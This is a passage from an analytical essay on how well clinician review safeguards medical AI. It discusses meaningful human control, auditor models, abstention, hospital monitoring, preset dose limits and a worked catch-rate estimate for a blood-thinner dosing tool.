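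A nominal review can weaken a patient's legal position. European data protection law gives people safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision. A patient may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation when a doctor has signed off on the output, even if the doctor only deferred to it.

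The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, including LLMs. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August discussion paper would rate risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would treat a device under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone. This distinction makes sense if clinicians catch errors, but if they catch only 10% of them, a supervised device is nearly as dangerous as an unsupervised one.

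### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person controls her own actions, and applied it to systems of people, software and rules. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply the conditions to medicine, where the people include patients, doctors, developers and the managers who decide how doctors must use a tool.

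The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond reliably to the relevant people's reasons, including their values and intentions. If a patient is on dialysis, for example, that should change how much fluid the patient gets. In the Nevada case described earlier, it did so only because a physician happened to overhear the nurse's objection, so the arrangement was not reliable.

Patients' reasons also matter for tracking. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that a hospital weakens tracking when it unfairly disregards what patients or clinicians know. Kathryn's opioid risk score rose because of her pet's medication. She could have explained the mistake, but her explanation could improve her care only if someone asked for it and acted on it.

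The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person to both understand what the technology can really do and recognize her own moral responsibility for what it does. Suppose a developer knows that a sepsis model does badly with patients on steroids but feels no responsibility for any particular patient. The night doctor feels responsible for her patient but doesn't know about the weakness. Neither meets the condition, even though together they have the knowledge and the sense of responsibility it requires.

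To meet these conditions, a hospital has to do more than provide an override button. The conditions also allow for control that doesn't depend on overriding. If a pharmacist programs the software never to propose rapid fluids for dialysis patients, her reason for that rule affects every fluid order for those patients, even when she is off duty.

The conditions don't specify how reliably staff must respond to relevant facts, but a hospital can test how reliably they do. It could give staff 50 pairs of simulated cases, with the tool's recommendations on screen. The cases in each pair would differ only in one fact that ought to change the treatment, such as whether the patient is on dialysis. If staff change the treatment in 45 pairs, they are responding to that fact most of the time. The hospital should add some pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, to check that staff aren't changing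 treatments at random. The test won't show whether staff respond to facts that its designers didn't think to include.

### Whether review is only symbolic

Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, summarizes a viewpoint article in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues. They argue that human review of medical AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection, for three reasons:

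- AI can spread existing inequalities on a scale that was not possible before.
- Some harms fall on people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once, and a single, supposedly neutral reviewer is unlikely to detect them.
- Clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning an output.

The third reason fits much of the evidence on time, workload and hospital rules, but its strength depends on the task. It is fair to call review "symbolic" when a doctor is clearing alerts at three in the morning. It is not fair when reviewers catch most of the errors, as they did in two cases. In the simulated intensive care unit, physicians with no time pressure would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, and radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses.

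The first two reasons are harder to answer, because more careful review wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a tool underestimates the risk for elderly women who speak little English, and a hospital with 100 doctors treats 40 such women a year. Most doctors will see one of these patients or none. They could all review every score carefully without noticing the pattern.

Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that it is unrealistic to expect someone always to be available to review outputs, and relying on such review may even increase risk. In these places, the software could instead check the clinician's decisions, as in the Kenyan clinics described earlier.

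#### The case for keeping it

*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop* also criticizes rules that assume adding a person automatically combines the strengths of people and machines, but it concludes that the person's role needs a clearer purpose. It argues that clinicians should interpret outputs together with patients, who can contribute knowledge as well as preferences, and that hospitals should use clinicians' judgments to improve the tools.

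The strongest practical argument for letting clinicians override a model's recommendations is that clinicians and patients know things that aren't in the record, such as a missed tablet. Even a more accurate model can't use facts that nobody has entered.

In the Hindustan Times opinion article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta cites a 2026 study in which an autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians. Gupta still thinks doctors are valuable for recognizing when a machine may be wrong and for understanding the patient. MIRA's result weakens the case for having doctors second-guess a diagnosis using only the information the software already has. It doesn't refute Gupta's view, because physicians can't examine a patient in a simulated case.

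A hospital can keep clinicians in the process for what they learn at the bedside without counting them as protection against errors they cannot see. Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and they want the organizations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability. Both proposals would give someone other than the clinician a reason to look for those errors.

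### Safeguards that rely less on the reviewer

#### Auditor models

An auditor model learns which of a main model's predictions are likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the software then hides those predictions from the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues simulated this in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), using emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The main model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

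The researchers took the clinicians' original decisions from the records and used three rules to simulate how they would respond to the predictions:

- They always accepted a prediction about a patient who was elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint.
- They accepted 20% of predictions about other patients, at random.
- They changed a decision only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected.

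The table shows how well each arrangement ranked patients by risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the range for three kinds of auditor.

| | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians who saw every prediction | Clinicians with doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
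| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

At discharge, the clinicians were better than the model, and seeing every prediction made them worse. The auditors prevented most or all of that harm. At triage, the model was better, and the auditors removed at least half of the benefit of seeing its predictions. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its clinicians outperform its model before it installs an auditor.

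The researchers also tried an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. At triage in Nashville, clinicians who saw all of its predictions scored 0.941. With one of the auditors, they scored 0.772, the same as with no AI.

The study used only simulated clinicians. Under the third rule, they ignored any prediction that a patient was healthier than they had thought, which leaves out an important kind of error, being misled by false reassurance. Real clinicians may find even a missing prediction reassuring, as some apparently did in the respiratory failure test described earlier.

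Brown and colleagues also warn that if the patient population changes and nobody updates the auditor, it may fail to hide the model's new errors. By then, staff may have learned to trust any prediction the auditor lets through.

#### Systems that abstain

A system can also withhold a recommendation when its uncertainty is high. Suppose a system would give wrong recommendations for 100 of 1,000 patients, and it abstains for 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. The remaining 800 recommendations contain 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

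Clinicians then have to decide about the other 200 patients without the tool, and these may be the hardest cases. If they get 30% of them wrong, they make 60 mistakes, as many as the tool would have made, and the hospital's staff have more work. Abstaining helps only if clinicians do better than the tool would have done with the same patients.

Withholding low-confidence recommendations also does nothing about errors that the model makes with high confidence. The clinician still sees those recommendations, and may doubt them even less because she knows that the system withholds the uncertain ones.

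#### Monitoring by the hospital

A hospital can detect patterns that no single doctor would see, such as underestimated risk for elderly women who speak little English. To do this, it has to break its results down by patient group and give someone the authority to switch the tool off.

Monitoring is slow, however. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month and a software update doubles its error rate from 5% to 10%. Experts review a random sample of 100 each month and raise an alarm if they find at least ten errors. They would rarely raise a false alarm at the old error rate, but would have only a 55% chance of detecting the change in the first month. Each month they miss it, the tool makes about 50 extra wrong recommendations.

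Patients' outcomes can take even longer to reveal a problem, especially if the tool predicts something as distant as death within a year.

The FDA may come to depend more on this kind of monitoring. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before its release and rely more on monitoring afterward. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that health care provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is probably true of the model itself, but only the hospital can easily observe how its own staff respond to it.

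#### Limits set in advance

Clinicians can also decide beforehand what a system may do. Gupta's article describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

For example, a doctor might allow such a system to raise a patient's daily dose by no more than two units at a time, up to a maximum of 40. If the patient takes 20 units and the software calculates 200 because of a typing error, the limit blocks the dose even if nobody notices the error. The doctor also sets the limit when she has time to think, instead of judging each dose as it arrives.

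A limit of 40 units of insulin won't block a dose of 36 for a patient who needs 24. The limit can also become unsafe if the patient's kidneys fail or she stops eating, so someone has to review it when her health changes. If the doctor sets it too low, the patient's blood sugar stays high even though the software has calculated the right dose.

Insulin suits this approach because a dose is a number and a glucose reading soon shows its effect. Setting a limit on a diagnosis is harder, but a hospital can restrict the actions that follow from it, for example by letting a sepsis alert trigger an automatic order for a blood test but not for two liters of fluid.

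### A worked estimate

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that recommends doses of a blood thinner. In a trial on past patients, 60 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong. Without the tool, the hospital's doctors choose the wrong dose for 50 of every 1,000 patients. When they use it, they reject 1% of its correct recommendations, or about 9 of 940. The table is based on the assumption that they choose the right dose whenever they catch an error and a wrong one whenever they reject a correct recommendation.

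| Catch rate | Errors left after review | Wrong doses in total | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 57 | Keep the tool off unless other safeguards remove many of its errors |
| 50% | 30 | 39 | Use the tool, but add dose limits and monitoring |
| 80% | 12 | 21 | Count review as a safeguard, and keep measuring the catch rate |

If reviewers catch 20% of the tool's errors, patients get more wrong doses than they did before the hospital had the tool. At 50%, they get fewer, but half of the tool's errors still reach them. At 80%, they get fewer than half as many wrong doses as they would from doctors working alone.

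Even then, the remaining errors may be too dangerous to accept. Suppose 10 of the 60 wrong doses could kill a patient, and doctors catch these as often as the rest. Two would get through for every 1,000 recommendations, or 24 a year if the hospital makes 1,000 recommendations a month. The hospital should block such doses with a fixed limit, however good its reviewers are.

A high catch rate also does little good if doctors achieve it by rejecting nearly every recommendation that looks unusual. If they catch 80% of the errors but reject 10% of the correct recommendations, they replace 94 correct doses with wrong ones. That brings the total to 106 wrong doses, about twice as many as without the tool.

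The hospital can only estimate its doctors' catch rate. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%, so between 6 and 20 of the tool's 60 errors could remain. A cautious hospital would plan for 20, and one that has never tested its doctors should plan for all 60.

The hospital also can't assume that two safeguards will catch different errors. Suppose 30 of the 60 wrong doses are obviously too high and the other 30 are only slightly wrong. Doctors catch 27 of the obvious errors and 3 of the subtle ones, or 50% overall. The hospital then adds a dose limit that blocks all 30 obvious errors. Doctors still catch only 3 of the subtle ones, so 27 errors get through, rather than the 15 the hospital might expect from a 50% catch rate.

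With the limit in place, the doctors correct 3 errors and reject about 9 correct recommendations. Unless those errors are much more harmful than the mistaken rejections, having doctors review every dose now does more harm than good. The hospital might do better to ask them to review doses only for patients whose records are likely to lack something important, such as those who have just arrived from another hospital.
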